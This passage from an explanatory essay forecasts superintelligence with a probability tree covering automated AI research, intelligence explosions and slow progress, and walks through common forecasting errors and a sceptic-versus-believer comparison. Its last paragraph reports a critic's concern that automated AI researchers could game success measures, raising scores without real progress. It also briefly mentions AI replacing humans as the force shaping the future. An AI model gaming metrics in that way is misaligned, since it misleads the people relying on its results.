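Across this range, the chance of superintelligence by 2040 nearly triples, while the chance by 2115 rises by about an eighth. x and y now differ by 70 percentage points instead of 17. The 15% for y fits the same slow progress as before. If AI could do nearly all AI research by 2033, a 2.1% yearly chance of superintelligence would give a 14% chance over the seven years to 2040.

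The value of a also matters a lot. The LEAP figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though AI research may be easier to automate than most professions. If a is 20%, raising e from 10% to 70% increases the chance of superintelligence by 2040 from about 5% to 14%. These totals are much lower, but the highest is still more than two and a half times the lowest.

Someone deciding what to do in the 2030s therefore needs a good estimate of e, even if the forecast for 2115 hardly depends on it.

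### Common mistakes

A forecast that treats an explosion as the only route to superintelligence leaves out the second and third branches. In the original tree, this gives 33% instead of 75%. The easiest way to find the mistake is to set e to zero. If the probability of superintelligence also falls to zero, the forecast has left out slow progress. This mistake is common in arguments that begin with evidence against runaway self-improvement and end by dismissing superintelligence altogether.

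To turn a simulation share, such as Tadepalli's 49%, into a probability, a forecaster also has to decide how far to trust the model and what to believe if it is wrong. Putting 49% directly into the tree gives the model a weight of 100%. If the forecaster instead sees a 60% chance that the model is a good guide, and a 25% chance of an explosion if it is not, e would be 0.60 × 0.49 + 0.40 × 0.25, or about 39%. The 60% and 25% are invented for illustration.

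Forecasters who build models often make this kind of adjustment themselves. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved the model's median date for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes. Surveys can cause the same confusion, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's 23% for rapid progress.

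A third mistake is to mix thresholds. In the institute's 2023 study, the median forecasts for "powerful AI" by 2100 were about 90%. The study defined this as AI that outperforms humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, a lower standard than superintelligence. Using the 90% as a forecast of superintelligence leaves out the rest of the takeoff, from powerful AI to superintelligence. The mistake is easiest to spot when a forecast gives a harder milestone a higher probability than an easier one it requires.

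Tadepalli's 49% for explosions also doesn't match e. It is too broad because it includes slow accelerations, and too narrow because it leaves out the hardware feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues describe.

Counting the same evidence more than once has a large effect on e. If METR's report on Anthropic is twice as likely when an explosion will follow automated research as when it will not, the odds double from 40:60 to 80:60, and e rises from 40% to 57%. Christiano's forecast and the AI Futures Project's both relied partly on that report. If the forecaster doubles the odds again for each of them, e reaches 84%, and the explosion forecast rises to 72% instead of 49%. To check for double counting, a forecaster can ask which numbers would have to change if METR withdrew its report. If three seemingly separate pieces of evidence would change, they should count as little more than one.

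Double counting can also make a forecast too low. The 85% estimate for *a* should already account for the chance of war or a ban, so a forecaster should not subtract for them again.

Finally, people confuse the chance of an event with its date. In the 2023 study, much of the apparent disagreement between the concerned group and the sceptics about whether AI would go badly was about timing. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, a narrower outcome with a much earlier deadline, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The concerned group put most of its probability for the very bad outcomes before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

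People forecasting superintelligence usually make this mistake by treating reasons to expect a delay as reasons to expect that it won't arrive. If slow progress has a 2.1% chance of producing superintelligence each year, starting ten years later lowers y from 80% to 75% and the total for 2115 by about 2.5 percentage points. A ten-year delay would be decisive only for an earlier deadline, such as 2040.

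### A sceptic and a believer

Two people who disagree about takeoff can use the same tree. In this table, the sceptic thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely and the believer thinks it is likely. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Sceptic, 2115 | Believer, 2115 | Sceptic, 2040 | Believer, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, AI can do nearly all AI research | 85% | 95% | 30% | 90% |
| e, an explosion follows | 10% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
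| x, superintelligence after an explosion | 95% | 99% | 80% | 95% |
| y, superintelligence without one | 75% | 85% | 10% | 30% |
| z, superintelligence without automated research | 5% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| **Explosion** | 8.5% | 71% | 3% | 68% |
| **Superintelligence** | 66% | 91% | 5% | 71% |

Both expect superintelligence by 2115, but their probabilities for superintelligence by 2040 differ by a factor of about 14. Surveying them only about 2115 might give the impression that they mostly agree.

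For 2115, the sceptic and the believer disagree mainly about e. If the sceptic adopted only the believer's e, the explosion forecast would rise from 8.5% to 64%, close to the believer's 71%, and the superintelligence forecast would rise from 66% to 77%. For 2040, they also disagree about whether AI will be able to do the research in time (a), and the effects of the two differences multiply. The believer's e alone would raise the sceptic's superintelligence forecast from 5% to 19%, the believer's a alone would raise it to 15%, and both together would raise it to 56%.

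Real forecasters show a similar pattern. In the institute's 2023 study, the median probability of powerful AI by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The gap is partly about society, because people could keep control of very capable AI. Some sceptics also thought that physical abilities would matter and that a "long tail" of tasks would still need humans. The institute did not establish when the sceptics expected superintelligence, so we cannot fill in the rest of the tree for them.

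In a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed in a "software-only singularity", which is the software version of e. Erdil put the chance of one over the next three years at 10% to 20%, compared with Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50%.

Each of these figures is a product of a and e for a very near deadline. Kokotajlo's product can exceed 50% only if both factors do, and if they are equal, each has to be above 71%. If Erdil accepted a 75% chance that AI could do the research in time, his e would be only 13% to 27%. He may well put that chance lower, which would make his e higher and mean that the two are closer on e than their totals suggest. It would be useful to ask them both how likely an explosion is if AI can already do nearly all AI research.

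The answer depends partly on whether AI research, like mathematics, has good measures of success. Patel names several in replies to critics, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel expects AI that is good at such research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is defining a measure that AI cannot game. If Wu is right, automated researchers could become very good at raising scores without making AI much more capable, and both a and e should be lower. Patel replied that real breakthroughs, such as the Transformer and reasoning models, helped with many tasks besides the ones their inventors tested. Progress that carries over to tests nobody trained for would therefore favor the believer over the sceptic, and progress on only a few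 chosen measures would do the opposite.
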